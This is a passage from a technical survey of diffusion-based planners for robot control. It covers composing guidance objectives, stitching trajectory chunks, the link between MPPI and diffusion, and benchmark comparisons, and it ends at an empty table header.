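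A user can also fix a middle column, but this creates two problems. If the ball must pass through a certain place, writing that place into column 150 requires the ball to be there at exactly step 150. The input is also unfamiliar to a network trained with clean values only at the two ends. *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner* shows that such planners can produce infeasible or needlessly poor routes when they must pass through an intermediate goal.

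The same paper also tested using a gradient to steer plans towards a piece of gold off the shortest route. With this method, the plan can reach the gold at any time step, but a guidance scale must again be chosen. Even within a single maze, the best scale varied with the gold's distance from the path the model would have taken without guidance.

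## How are several objectives or skills combined in one plan?

Diffusion planners combine objectives by adding gradients. A robot that stacks blocks, for example, must pick up the right block and also put it in the right place. If each requirement has its own factor h, the planner aims at

p̃(τ) ∝ p(τ) · h₁(τ) · h₂(τ)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so

∇ log p̃(τ) = ∇ log p(τ) + ∇ log h₁(τ) + ∇ log h₂(τ)

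The denoiser supplies the first term. The user can include a new objective by adding its gradient, without changing the denoiser, but an objective that must be learned still needs its own predictor. Some planners combine penalties on infeasible plans with return guidance in this way.

### One model, several tasks

Janner and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot arm and four blocks. They trained one Diffuser on 10,000 demonstrations from a conventional planner and used it for three tasks, changing only h between them. They compared it with two offline algorithms, CQL and BCQ. A score of 100 means perfect execution.

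| Task | Guidance terms | BCQ | CQL | Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the tallest possible tower | none | 0.0 | 24.4 | 58.7 |
| Stack the blocks in a given order | two | 0.0 | 0.0 | 45.6 |
| Match a reference arrangement | two | 0.0 | 0.0 | 58.9 |

To put block A on block B, the first term comes from a classifier, trained on the same demonstrations, that estimates whether A sits on B in a given state. It steers the end of the plan towards the required stack. The second term needs no training:

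−Σ (cₜ − 1)², summed over roughly the first 64 steps of a 128-step plan

Here cₜ is the entry of the plan that records whether the arm is touching block A, with 1 meaning contact. This term steers the arm to touch the correct block early. The two terms act mostly on different parts of the plan, so they are unlikely to conflict.

CQL sometimes built a tower but never met a specified goal, so its zeros show a lack of flexibility. BCQ failed even without a specified goal, so its zeros in the other tasks add little information. Diffuser's guided scores are at most 0.2 points higher than its unguided score, a negligible difference. Guidance redirected stacking skills the model had already learned, but there is no sign that it made the arm better at stacking.

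### Combining conditions learned in training

Decision Diffuser instead learns its conditions, which are labels for returns, constraints or skills, during training. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the user asks for 1. To combine several conditions y₁, …, yₙ, *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?* extends classifier-free guidance to

ε̃ = ε_θ(τⁱ, blank) + ω · Σⱼ [ε_θ(τⁱ, yⱼ) − ε_θ(τⁱ, blank)]

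Suppose the unconditional prediction for one entry is 0.3, and the predictions under two conditions are 0.5 and 0.2. The conditions change the prediction by +0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.1, so with a guidance weight of ω = 1.8 the combined prediction is 0.3 + 1.8 × 0.1 = 0.48. To avoid a condition, the user subtracts its difference instead of adding it. The model can't combine conditions with "or", because that requires the probability of a plan under each condition, but the network estimates only gradients.

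When a simulated gripper pushed a cube and the actions were changes of position, a planner that left the actions to an inverse dynamics model succeeded 87.8% of the time, about the same as the 87.3% for a version that also generated the actions. When the actions were joint torques, which change more abruptly, the planner with the inverse dynamics model succeeded 84.7% of the time and the other version 71.8%.

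Three experiments combined conditions that the model had learned separately:

- **Two circles.** Training trajectories ended either inside a circle of radius 1 or outside a circle of radius 0.7. Asked for both, the planner ended in the ring between them 91.3% of the time, compared with 100% for each condition alone.
- **Block orders.** Each training label stated one fact, such as that block 1 is higher than block 2. The planner succeeded 60.4% of the time on average with a single constraint and 63.8% with several.
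- **Gaits.** A four-legged robot had separate demonstrations of bounding, pacing and trotting. When the planner combined bounding and pacing, a classifier labelled 60.1% of time steps as bounding and 38.5% as pacing, according to the paper's table (the text swaps the two numbers).

The block result is weaker evidence of new behaviour than it appears. The paper describes the demonstrations as four-block towers, and any such tower satisfies several orderings at once. The model had therefore probably seen the requested arrangements in training, but never with the combined labels. A hand-designed controller followed the planned states, so the result does not test the inverse dynamics model.

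The robot in the gait experiment switched between bounding and pacing, which is useful but differs from what the product of the two conditions describes. Every demonstration showed a single gait, so no recorded trajectory satisfies both conditions, and an exact product would give all of them zero probability. Adding the two labels and feeding the sum to the network failed to produce any gait, because the network had never received such an input.

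### Why adding scores misses the product

The formula for combining conditions assumes that they are independent given the plan. This holds for a finished plan, which determines whether each condition is true. But the sampler applies the formula to noisy plans, where the conditions can depend on each other. Suppose the two conditions are that the plan ends inside a large circle and outside a small circle within it. A noisy plan has a 30% chance of ending inside the small circle, 30% of ending in the ring between the circles and 40% of ending outside the large circle. It therefore has a 60% chance of meeting the first condition and a 70% chance of meeting the second. Multiplying these gives 42%, but the true chance of meeting both is 30%.

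Du, Durkan and colleagues (2023) identify the general problem in *Reduce, Reuse, Recycle*. To sample from the product of two models' distributions, a sampler needs the score of that product after noise is added. Adding the two models' scores instead gives the score of the product of the two noisy distributions.

The product of two Gaussians, each with mean 0 and variance 1, is proportional to exp(−x²/2) · exp(−x²/2) = exp(−x²), which is a Gaussian with variance 1/2. Adding noise of variance 1 to samples from this product gives a variance of 1.5, so the correct score at this noise level is −x/1.5. If the noise is instead added to each Gaussian before they are multiplied, each has variance 2 and their product has variance 1. The sum of their scores is therefore −x, which pulls samples towards the centre 1.5 times as strongly as the correct score.

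These errors add up over a run. If a sampler starts from almost pure noise and follows the summed scores in very small steps, adding fresh noise at each, its samples end with a variance of 1/3 instead of 1/2. With a deterministic sampler, they end with almost no variance. A planner that combined two objectives this way would produce less varied plans even if both of its models were perfect.

Diffuser's return guidance avoids this error. Its predictors estimate average returns, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so adding two gradients is the same as guiding by the total return. Guiding by average returns is still inexact, even with a single objective.

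Du and colleagues fix this by changing only the sampler. At intermediate noise levels, the product of the two noisy distributions is not the right distribution, but it is a proper one, and it becomes the right product when no noise is left. They run several extra sampling steps, such as Langevin steps, at each noise level until the samples match that level's product, then reduce the noise and repeat. In the Gaussian example, the samples would have variance 1 when the noise variance is 1, and variance 1/2 at the end.

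In two-dimensional tests where the true product distribution was known, taking extra sampling steps at each noise level raised the average log-likelihood of the samples from −6.47 to 2.40. Using the same computation for more ordinary denoising steps raised it only to −2.92, so the added computation alone explains less than half of the gain.

In a test on images of simple shapes, where the model had to put one to five objects in given places, extra sampling steps helped even when there was only one object and so nothing to combine. They raised accuracy from 70.8% to 79.1% for one object and from 57.4% to 62.3% for five. Since the gain was larger for one object, the extra steps must also correct errors that don't come from combination. The best sampler, which can reject bad moves because its model outputs a log-probability, reached 91.6% and 72.7%. Samplers with extra steps can take five times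 as long, and models that output a log-probability double the memory and computation on top of that. This much computation would be a problem for a planner that replans at every step.

### Joining short plans into long ones

Planners can also combine skills one after another, for example when a task requires a long trip but the recordings may contain only short ones. Diffuser's local convolutions can join familiar pieces within one array, but an array much longer than the training trajectories may fall outside what the model has learned. In one set of maze tests with only short recordings, Decision Diffuser succeeded in 0%, 30% and 0% of episodes as the maze grew.

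Luo, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition*, reached 100% in all three mazes with a planner called CompDiffuser. It divides a long plan into K overlapping chunks, each as long as a training segment, and models the whole as a product of local terms:

p(τ | start, goal) ∝ p(τ₁ | start, τ₂) · p(τ₂ | τ₁, τ₃) · … · p(τ_K | τ_K₋₁, goal)

Luo and colleagues train one network to learn all the terms. They cut a recorded trajectory into overlapping chunks, add the same level of noise to each, and train the network to predict the noise in one chunk from that chunk and the overlapping parts of its noisy neighbours. The network also receives the true start for the first chunk and the true goal for the last.

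Planning begins with K chunks of pure noise. At each noise level, the sampler denoises the chunks from first to last, conditioning each on the already cleaner version of the chunk before it and the current version of the chunk after it. This lets the position of one chunk influence its neighbours while all of them are still noisy. At the end, a weighted average blends the overlaps. Denoising all chunks in parallel is faster but less accurate. Without replanning, the parallel method had a 45% success rate on PointMaze-Giant, a very large maze for a ball, compared with 53% for the sequential method.

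The main tests use OGBench, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from offline data. In its stitching datasets, each recorded trip covers at most four blocks of the maze, but the test routes can cover 30. On PointMaze-Giant, CompDiffuser succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 50% for the best of six offline reinforcement learning methods and 29% for Generative Skill Chaining, an earlier method that averages neighbouring chunks where they overlap. On AntMaze-Giant, the success rates were 65%, 21% and 20% respectively.

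Those results depend heavily on replanning whenever the agent strays too far from its current plan. Without replanning, CompDiffuser's success rate on AntMaze-Giant fell from 65% to 27%. Success also fell when the plan described more of the robot's body. With replanning, the rate was 65% when plans included only position, 41% when they added joint positions and 28% when they also added joint velocities.

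The user must also choose K, the number of chunks. In PointMaze-Giant, 7 to 12 chunks worked about equally well, with the best results at 9 or 10. With too many chunks, the plan moved back and forth to use up the spare steps, as also happens when an inpainted plan has too long a horizon.

### Letting chunks push back

CompDiffuser's chunks influence each other through the network's inputs, but the mathematics of this influence is incomplete. *Energy-based Compositional Diffusion Planning* (Sun, Mishra et al., 2026) proves that stitching chunks by averaging or overwriting their overlaps generally follows a field that is not the score of any distribution over whole trajectories.

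The proof uses a symmetry that every score has. A score is the gradient of a log-probability, so a small change in entry b must change the score for entry a by as much as the same change in a would change the score for b. Suppose b is on the boundary of a chunk and a is inside the chunk. The network predicts a from b, so changing b changes the update of a. The stitching rule sets b without regard to a, so changing a doesn't change the update of b. The symmetry therefore fails unless other terms cancel the difference.

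Their method, Energy-based Compositional Diffuser (ECD), begins with a single number that measures how badly the chunks fit together:

E(τ) = Σₖ ‖τₖ − μₖ(bₖ)‖² / (2σ²)

Here μₖ(bₖ) is the network's prediction for chunk k given its boundary bₖ, and σ² is the noise variance. The full version also has weights that prevent overlapping states from counting twice. A gradient step that lowers E moves each chunk towards its prediction, much as stitching does, but it also moves the boundary towards values that would make the prediction match the chunk. Sun and colleagues call this second effect the boundary reaction.

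For example, suppose that the network predicts a as 0.8 · b, and that a = −1 and b = 1. The prediction is 0.8, so a is 1.8 too low. Stitching raises a and leaves b unchanged. The boundary reaction also pushes b down, with a force of 0.8 × 1.8/σ² = 1.44/σ², compared with 1.8/σ² on a. The two ends meet somewhere in between, and the symmetry holds.

Computing this reaction exactly requires differentiating through the network. Sun and colleagues approximate it by assuming that each state depends mainly on the ones just before and after it, which reduces the calculation to a sparse system of linear equations. On PointMaze-Giant, this approximation took 8 seconds per episode instead of 17, with 84% success instead of 86%. The assumption could fail in tasks where contact or delayed effects link distant steps.

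The correction improved on CompDiffuser in Sun and colleagues' tests, but their figures for CompDiffuser differ from those originally reported. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | CompDiffuser, reported by Luo and colleagues | CompDiffuser, rerun by Sun and colleagues | ECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze-Giant | 68 | 77 | 84 |
| AntMaze-Large | 86 | 74 | 82 |
| AntMaze-Giant | 65 | 72 | 82 |
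| HumanoidMaze-Large | 72 | 59 | 64 |

ECD scored 5 to 10 points higher than the rerun of CompDiffuser, which used the same trained networks. This is the fairer comparison, but the two sets of CompDiffuser results differ by 7 to 13 points, so the gain is no larger than the variation between implementations. On HumanoidMaze-Giant, ECD reached 49%, below the 67% that Luo and colleagues reported for CompDiffuser.

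ECD was also much faster than a method that resamples repeatedly to make chunks agree. On AntMaze-Giant, ECD took 25 seconds per episode, while that method needed 168 seconds to match ECD's 82%.

A valid energy does not guarantee the right distribution. Sun and colleagues describe their energy as a measure of compatibility, not the likelihood of a long trajectory. Their sampler also adds the correction to CompDiffuser's ordinary update, so the full procedure still does not follow the score of any distribution. The theory therefore supports adding the boundary reaction, but the evidence that this improves the plans is only experimental.

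### When the terms disagree

Chunks can be individually sound and still disagree about the route. If a corridor splits into an upper and a lower branch, one chunk may enter the upper branch and the next may leave the lower one, so that the joined path goes through the wall. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marginal-Preserving Coupled Diffusion Composition for Long-Horizon Planning*, trace part of the problem to the starting noise, which is normally independent for each chunk. They make the noise of neighbouring chunks correlated while keeping each chunk's own noise standard Gaussian, as the network expects. In a simple model where the sign of one noise coordinate decides the branch, two chunks with correlation χ agree with probability

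1/2 + arcsin(χ)/π

This is 50% for independent noise, 67% at χ = 0.5 and 86% at χ = 0.9. In the OGBench tests, correlated noise succeeded more often than independent noise and took almost no extra computation.

*Coarse-to-Fine Compositional Diffusion for Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) points out that merging overlaps makes a plan locally consistent but does not determine its global structure. *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) penalizes disagreement between neighbouring chunks and also steers each chunk towards common, well-learned behaviour. *Compositional Visual Planning via Inference-Time Diffusion Scaling* (2026) applies the overlapping-chunk approach to video.

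If two hard constraints cannot both hold, there is no distribution to sample from, as with an unreachable goal. Decision Diffuser still returns a plan in this case, but the resulting behaviour is incoherent.

With softer objectives, the result is a compromise that may satisfy neither. Take a single number x with a standard Gaussian prior and two goals, at 4 and −4, each with a squared-distance penalty of the form −(x ∓ 4)²/2. With inverse temperatures β₁ and β₂, the exact tilted distribution has

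mean = 4(β₁ − β₂) / (1 + β₁ + β₂), variance = 1 / (1 + β₁ + β₂)

With β₁ and β₂ both set to 3, the plans cluster tightly around 0, halfway between the goals. If the goals are two doors, the plans lead to the wall between them. With β₁ = 3 and β₂ = 1, the mean moves only to 1.6. Raising both weights tenfold, to 30 and 10, shifts the mean only to about 1.95 but cuts the variance from 0.2 to about 0.02. Larger weights in the same ratio therefore concentrate the plans more tightly around the compromise without bringing them much closer to either goal.

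In practice, users choose weights by trial. For block stacking, Janner and colleagues kept the guidance scale they used for most locomotion tasks. Decision Diffuser applies the same guidance scale ω to every condition, chosen for each task from 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. Sun and colleagues' correction has a separate scale for each of its two parts.

With a shared scale ω, the overall strength of guidance can change as conditions are added. Each condition adds its own guidance term, so two conditions that mean the same thing have the effect of one condition at twice the scale. With separate weights, each new objective adds another number to tune, in its own units, and the best value for one may change when the user adjusts another.

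With exact tilting, a user could choose the weights in a more principled way, by setting a target average for each return and solving for the weights. Among all distributions that reach a set of attainable targets, the closest to the prior in KL divergence is the prior tilted with a separate β for each return. This extends the single-return result, in which one β reaches a required average return with the least change from the prior. Each β is the rate at which the minimum KL divergence, in nats, increases as its target is raised. The summed gradients of a real sampler would meet the targets only approximately.

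## How does diffusion planning compare with classical trajectory optimization?

Guided diffusion planners and classical sampling-based trajectory optimizers do closely related computations, repeatedly moving a plan towards better plans nearby. They differ mainly in how they generate candidate plans. A diffusion planner uses a prior learned from recorded trajectories, while a classical optimizer adds random noise to its last plan and simulates the result. With an accurate simulator, the classical approach needs no data and its predicted states always follow from its actions, but it struggles when random changes rarely produce useful plans.

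### Three ways to search by sampling

Trajectory optimization looks for the action sequence with the lowest total cost C, which is the negative of the return. Gradient-based solvers work well when the dynamics and the cost are smooth. A walking robot's feet make and break contact with the ground, and these abrupt changes make gradients unreliable. Sampling methods avoid gradients by simulating many action sequences and comparing their costs, so they can also use a learned model that supplies no gradients, as *Real-Time Whole-Body Control of Legged Robots with Model-Predictive Path Integral Control* (2024) notes for off-road driving.

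Suppose the plan is a single control value and the optimizer tries random changes of +0.5, −0.2 and +1.0, which give costs of 1, 2 and 4.

- **Random shooting** keeps the cheapest candidate, so the control changes by +0.5.
- **The cross-entropy method** keeps the best few and fits a new Gaussian to them. If it keeps two, the control changes by +0.15, and the next round samples around that value with a standard deviation of 0.35.
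- **Model predictive path integral control (MPPI)** averages all the changes and gives the cheaper ones more weight.

For a control sequence U and random perturbations εₙ, the MPPI update is

U ← U + Σₙ wₙεₙ, with wₙ = exp(−C(U + εₙ)/λ) / Σₘ exp(−C(U + εₘ)/λ)

With the temperature λ set to 1, the three exponentials are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.018, which give weights of 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The control changes by 0.71 × 0.5 − 0.26 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 1.0 ≈ +0.34. As λ falls towards zero, the lowest-cost candidate gets all the weight and MPPI becomes random shooting. As λ grows, the weights become equal and the change approaches the plain average of the perturbations, which is close to zero when there are many.

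In the receding-horizon version that *Dense Temporal Motion Retargeting for Legged Robots* (2026) uses, the controller makes one such update, executes the first action, and shifts the rest of the plan forward one step to initialize the next update. This serves the same purpose as warm-starting in Diffuser.

### Why an MPPI update is a denoising step

The costs define a distribution over plans, proportional to exp(−C(U)/λ), which favours cheap plans. Adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to samples from it gives a smoothed version q. Up to a constant, q(U) is the average of exp(−C(U + ε)/λ) over perturbations ε. Differentiating the Gaussian inside this average brings down a factor of ε/σ², so

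∇ log q(U) = (1/σ²) · E[exp(−C(U + ε)/λ) · ε] / E[exp(−C(U + ε)/λ)]

Multiplying the score of the smoothed distribution by σ² gives the weighted average of the perturbations, which is the MPPI update with unlimited samples. *Unifying Model Predictive Path Integral Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Diffusion Models* (Li and Chen, 2025) derives this result and compares it with the reverse process of a diffusion model. A reverse step from noise variance σₐ² down to σ_b² moves the sample by (σₐ² − σ_b²) times the score and then adds fresh noise. If σ_b is zero, the step adds no noise and is the same as MPPI's.

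MPPI treats its current plan as a noisy copy of a good one and replaces it in one step with the best estimate of the original. The next update assumes the same noise level. A diffusion sampler takes many smaller steps and lowers the noise level as it goes.

Li and Chen also say that Diffuser's guided step follows the same rule as MPPI, but this is only loosely true. MPPI uses simulated costs to estimate the gradient of the logarithm of an average exponential, which is the form exact guidance needs. Diffuser uses the gradient of a learned average return, which is easier to compute but inexact.

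### From high noise to low

Pan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Diffusion for Trajectory Optimization*, turn the link into a planner that uses a known simulator and no training data. An ordinary diffusion model has examples from its target distribution but no formula for it. Here the user has a formula but no examples. The target is proportional to exp(−C(Y)/λ) for every plan Y that obeys the dynamics and the constraints, and zero for every other plan. At each noise level i, with cᵢ falling as the noise rises, the planner does the following:

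1. Draw candidate plans from a Gaussian centred on Y/√cᵢ with variance (1 − cᵢ)/cᵢ. These are the clean plans that could lie behind Y if all plans were equally likely beforehand.
2. Run each candidate's controls through the simulator and replace its states with the ones that result.
3. Weight each candidate by exp(−C/λ), or by zero if it breaks a constraint.
4. Compute the weighted average Ȳ, and estimate the score as (√cᵢ · Ȳ − Y)/(1 − cᵢ).
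5. Take one uphill step and rescale. The terms in Y cancel, and the new plan is √cᵢ₋₁ · Ȳ.

The next round divides by √cᵢ₋₁ again, so it centres its candidates on Ȳ. Model-Based Diffusion is therefore a sequence of MPPI updates whose search noise shrinks each round. The wide noise in early rounds blurs the cost landscape and hides small local optima, and the narrow noise in later rounds refines the details. With a fixed noise width, strengthening one of these effects weakens the other.

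Pan and colleagues tested the method on six simulated locomotion tasks and on Push T, where a sphere must push a T-shaped block into position. They used 100 noise levels and usually 100 candidates per level, or 10,000 simulated runs for each 50-step plan. They compared the method with reinforcement learning (RL) and with CEM (the cross-entropy method), MPPI and CMA-ES, which also adapts the shape of its search noise. CEM, MPPI and CMA-ES all used the same number of samples and rounds. The table gives the average reward per step and the computing time in seconds.

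| Task | CMA-ES | CEM | MPPI | RL | Model-Based Diffusion | Its time | RL time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1.12 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 1.40 | 1.53 | 27 | 1,066 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 2.31 | 27 | 259 |
| Ant | 1.18 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 3.26 | 3.80 | 16 | 167 |
| Walker2D | 0.83 | 1.06 | 0.90 | 1.09 | 2.63 | 35 | 302 |
| Humanoid standing up | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 18 | 269 |
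| Humanoid running | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.80 | 2.92 | 30 | 215 |
| Push T | 0.39 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.63 | 0.67 | 633 | 4,046 |

The comparison with reinforcement learning is uneven because reinforcement learning trains a policy once, and that policy can then react to any state almost instantly. Model-Based Diffusion takes 16 seconds or more to compute one fixed sequence of controls from one starting state. The comparisons with CEM and MPPI are more informative because both methods took almost exactly as long as Model-Based Diffusion.

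Random search also fails when few samples get near the goal, and shrinking the noise doesn't solve this. To get a car around a U-shaped obstacle, Pan and colleagues had to give their planner a path from a search algorithm. The algorithm used simplified dynamics, so the car could not follow the path exactly. Each candidate's weight was the larger of its ordinary weight and a weight for staying close to that path. The path therefore guided the search while the candidates were poor and lost its influence once they scored better than the path. The planner refined the path into one the car could drive. Without the path, it struggled to find any feasible route.

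### How much does shrinking the noise add?

A later paper, *Adaptive Linear Path Model-Based Diffusion* (Shimizu and Tomizuka, 2026), reran all three methods with equal samples and rounds and found a much smaller advantage over CEM and MPPI. The table shows the average reward per step, and the classical score is the better of CEM and MPPI.

| Task | Classical, Pan and colleagues | Model-Based Diffusion, Pan and colleagues | Classical, Shimizu and Tomizuka | Model-Based Diffusion, Shimizu and Tomizuka | With linear path |
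|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.91 | 1.53 | 2.31 | 2.74 | 2.74 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.22 | 2.31 | 2.10 | 2.53 | 2.73 |
| Ant | 0.85 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 3.67 | 3.76 |
| Walker2D | 1.06 | 2.63 | 2.08 | 2.31 | 2.36 |

In the original tests, Model-Based Diffusion scored 1.7 to 10 times as high as the better classical method. In the rerun, it led by 11% to 20% on three tasks and trailed slightly on Ant. The simulator settings may differ between the papers, so their scores can't be compared directly. But the change in the gap suggests that the original classical baselines were poorly tuned, which makes the smaller advantage the safer estimate.

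The last column reports Shimizu and Tomizuka's own change to the noise schedule. In the original schedule, each step adds a small amount of noise, so the initial search width depends on the number of steps as well as the noise per step. With the published settings, the candidates' standard deviation starts at about 0.81 for 100 steps, but at only 0.16 for 5 steps and 0.1 for 2. A user who cuts steps to save time therefore unintentionally narrows the search. In two one-dimensional tests with few steps, the original schedule never reached the optimum.

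Their replacement is a linear path that mixes plan and noise as (1 − t) · plan + t · noise, which gives the candidates a standard deviation of t/(1 − t). The user picks the largest standard deviation, for example from the range of controls that the robot allows, and the number of steps no longer affects it. The linear path matched or beat the original on five of six tasks. On the sixth, a robot-arm task called Pusher, it scored −0.74 and the original scored −0.53.

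Shimizu and Tomizuka also trained a small policy to choose the search width and the number of steps from the current state. On a path-tracking task for a mobile robot, the policy searched more widely near obstacles than on open stretches. Its reward was −3,342, compared with −3,465 for fixed settings, but the standard deviation was about 130 across five runs, so the gain may be due to chance.

### Planning fast enough to control a robot

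Ten thousand simulated runs per plan are too many for a robot that must act many times a second. DIAL-MPC (Xue and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shrinking noise but starts each plan from the previous one and uses only a few rounds. *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compared it with plain MPPI on a simulated four-legged robot with a target walking speed of 1.5 metres per second. With five rounds, DIAL-MPC reached 1.32 metres per second and took 0.137 seconds per computation, while plain MPPI reached 1.01 metres per second and took 0.032 seconds. A third method, which reused each batch of simulated trajectories for several updates, came close to DIAL-MPC's walking speed in about a quarter of the computing time.

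Performance depends on how rapidly the noise fluctuates as well as on its size. *LP-MPPI* (2025) improved DIAL-MPC's results by 24% and 41% on two simulated four-legged robots by filtering out the rapid fluctuations in its noise.

Simulated runs could also replace the recordings that a diffusion planner learns from. *PegasusFlow* (Ye, Gao and colleagues, 2025) estimates scores from many robots simulated in parallel, with the aim of training diffusion planners for robots that have no expert demonstrations. Its optimizer succeeded in every trial of a barrier-crossing task when it started from a reinforcement-learning policy's plan.

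### What a learned prior changes

MPPI samples its candidates from a Gaussian around the last plan, which contains no information about sensible behaviour. This explains its low scores in Maze2D even with the true dynamics. A diffusion planner starts from complete routes that resemble the recordings. It can also fix the goal at the end of the plan, whereas an optimizer that simulates forwards from the start can only reward plans that happen to reach the goal.

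MPPI simulates every candidate's actions to get its states, so the planner can't be misled by a path through a wall, which a whole-plan denoiser can produce. However, MPPI returns an average of the candidates without simulating it, so the returned plan may hit an obstacle that the candidates pass on different sides. Shrinking the noise over iterations helps, because later candidates lie close together and tend to pass on the same side.

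The temperature also means something different in each method. Suppose x is a single number with a goal at 4 and cost (x − 4)²/2, and MPPI starts from x = 0 with λ = 1 and search noise of variance 1. The first update moves x to 2, the mean of the tilted distribution for a standard Gaussian prior at β = 1/λ = 1. The second moves it to 3 and the third to 3.5. Each update tilts a new Gaussian centred on the latest plan, so nothing pulls x back towards 0. Exact diffusion guidance at β = 1 keeps the prior fixed, so its samples would average 2 regardless of the number of denoising steps. An average of 3.5 would need β = 7.

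In this example, MPPI's λ sets how fast the plan moves but not where it ends up. Li and Chen describe some versions of MPPI that add a term to the weights to tie every update to a fixed base distribution. With a standard Gaussian as the base, these versions would stay at 2, as the diffusion planner does. In Model-Based Diffusion, λ defines the target distribution, and Pan and colleagues prove that the cost of samples from it approaches the minimum as λ goes to zero. Their planner climbs towards the peak of the target instead of sampling from it, so its plans are less varied.

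Lowering λ is therefore less dangerous than raising a guidance scale if the simulator is accurate. Too low a value gives nearly all the weight to one candidate and makes the update noisy, but it doesn't push the plan towards states that the robot can't reach. A learned simulator doesn't provide this protection, as Tian and colleagues showed for the cross-entropy method in their wall task.

### Does a diffusion model need its own planner?

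Diffuser did no better than random when used as an ordinary dynamics model inside MPPI. Janner and colleagues credited its usual success to coupling modelling with planning.

Other explanations fit the result equally well. MPPI's random perturbations produce jerky action sequences unlike anything in the recordings, and Diffuser's predictions for them are probably poor. Diffuser also learned states and actions together, so to predict the effect of a given action sequence, it has to hold the actions fixed and fill in the states, which overwriting does only approximately. The main text reports the test in one sentence, without scores, so readers can't tell which explanation is right.

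*Diffusion Model Predictive Control* (Zhou, Swaminathan et al., 2024) provides the best evidence against the stronger reading. Its system, D-MPC, trains two diffusion models. One proposes action sequences like those in the recordings, and the other predicts the states that a given sequence would produce. A third network estimates the return. D-MPC plans by random shooting, except that the candidates come from a learned model. At every step, it draws N action sequences, predicts their outcomes, and executes the first action of the best one.

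Zhou and colleagues started from MBOP, an earlier planner that uses MPPI and one-step networks, and replaced its parts. The table gives average scores on six D4RL locomotion datasets.

| Source of actions | Dynamics model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MBOP: one-step network with MPPI | One-step network | 33.1 |
| One-step diffusion | One-step network | 52.9 |
| One-step diffusion | One-step diffusion | 53.3 |
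| Whole-sequence diffusion | One-step network | 57.1 |
| Whole-sequence diffusion | One-step diffusion | 57.8 |
| Whole-sequence diffusion | Step-by-step transformer | 59.8 |
| Whole-sequence diffusion | Whole-sequence diffusion | 66.0 |

The largest gain came from combining better candidates with simpler selection, though that row doesn't separate their effects. With the same source of actions, the whole-sequence dynamics model added another 8 points over one-step diffusion and predicted long trajectories more accurately, so prediction accuracy does matter when the planner proposes sensible actions.

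Zhou and colleagues list Diffuser at 63.8 on these datasets, slightly below D-MPC. Janner and colleagues' own Diffuser results on the same six datasets average 66.4, so the two planners are about equal. Diffusion can therefore produce good results whether the model and planner are coupled or separate.

Keeping the dynamics model separate helps when the machine changes. Zhou and colleagues limited the torque of one foot joint on a simulated walker. D-MPC's score fell from 76.2 to 22.7, and Diffuser's fell to 25.9. They then collected 100 episodes on the damaged walker and fine-tuned only D-MPC's dynamics model, which raised its score to 30.7, recovering only about 15% of the loss. Diffuser has no separate dynamics model, so they fine-tuned all of it. Its score dropped to 6.8, probably because it also learned to imitate the poor behaviour in the new episodes.

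A generative dynamics model can also work inside MPPI. *STRIDE* (2026) used one based on flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion, to control a four-legged robot in simulation and on hardware. A learned policy supplied MPPI's starting plan, so the search began near sensible behaviour. Diffuser's test may not have had such a starting point.

### Guided diffusion on a walking robot

Huang and colleagues keep Diffuser's joint model of states and actions. Their planner uses reward gradients and joint limits, and chooses among several candidate plans. They run it as a predictive controller on a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2.

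Huang and colleagues found that guiding plans with gradients and choosing the best of many plans both helped in simulation, where they measured penalties on six objectives, such as saving energy or keeping balance. On four of the six, a single guided plan had a lower penalty than the best of 100 unguided plans. Choosing the best of 100 guided plans lowered the penalty further on five of the six. On the real robot, a new height reward made it lower its body from 25 to 18 centimetres, although the recordings included walking only at each height and never a change from one to the other.

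The controller plans 11 steps ahead, which is 0.22 seconds at 50 actions per second. A simple implementation ran at 33 actions per second with a delay of 198 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues reached 50 per second with a delay of 21 milliseconds by starting each plan from a shifted copy of the previous one and computing the next plan while the robot executed the current one.

The prior learned from recordings alone was too weak for the robot to walk reliably. At target speeds of 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 metres per second, the robot completed 20%, 10% and 0% of its 10-metre walks. After Huang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on its own simulated attempts, weighted towards those with high returns, the robot completed all of them.

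## Which design choices drive performance?

Published planners usually differ in several parts at once, so it is hard to say which part caused a gap between their scores. In *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?*, Lu, Han and colleagues (2025) trained and evaluated more than 6,000 diffusion models. They searched for the best overall design, then changed one component of it at a time. Surprisingly, best-of-N selection, which draws many unguided plans and executes the one the critic scores highest, did better than guided sampling on most tasks.

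The main tests cover nine D4RL datasets: three from Maze2D, four from AntMaze and two from Franka Kitchen, where a simulated robot arm completes a series of kitchen tasks. Lu and colleagues then repeated the comparisons on eight Adroit datasets, in which a robotic hand must open a door, hammer a nail, turn a pen or move a ball.

### The resulting baseline

The best design is Diffusion Veteran, or DV, the planner that SAGE later extended. For each decision, it does the following:

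1. Draw 50 plans without guidance, each starting at the current state. A plan contains only states, spaced several time steps apart.
2. Score each finished plan with a critic that predicts its discounted return, and keep the best.
3. Give the current state and the next planned state to an inverse dynamics model, which outputs an action.
4. Execute the action and plan again.

The stride is the spacing between planned states. In Maze2D, DV plans 32 states at a stride of 15, so a plan covers 465 time steps.

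DV averaged 163.6 on Maze2D, 83.2 on AntMaze and 83.8 on Kitchen, compared with 119.5, 13.3 and 54.1 for Diffuser. Part of the Maze2D gap probably comes from the rewards used to train DV's critic, which subtract 1 for every time step and so favour fast routes, whereas Diffuser's inpainting does not favour speed.

The table shows what happened when Lu and colleagues changed parts of DV.

| Version | Maze2D | AntMaze | Kitchen |
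|---|---|---|---|
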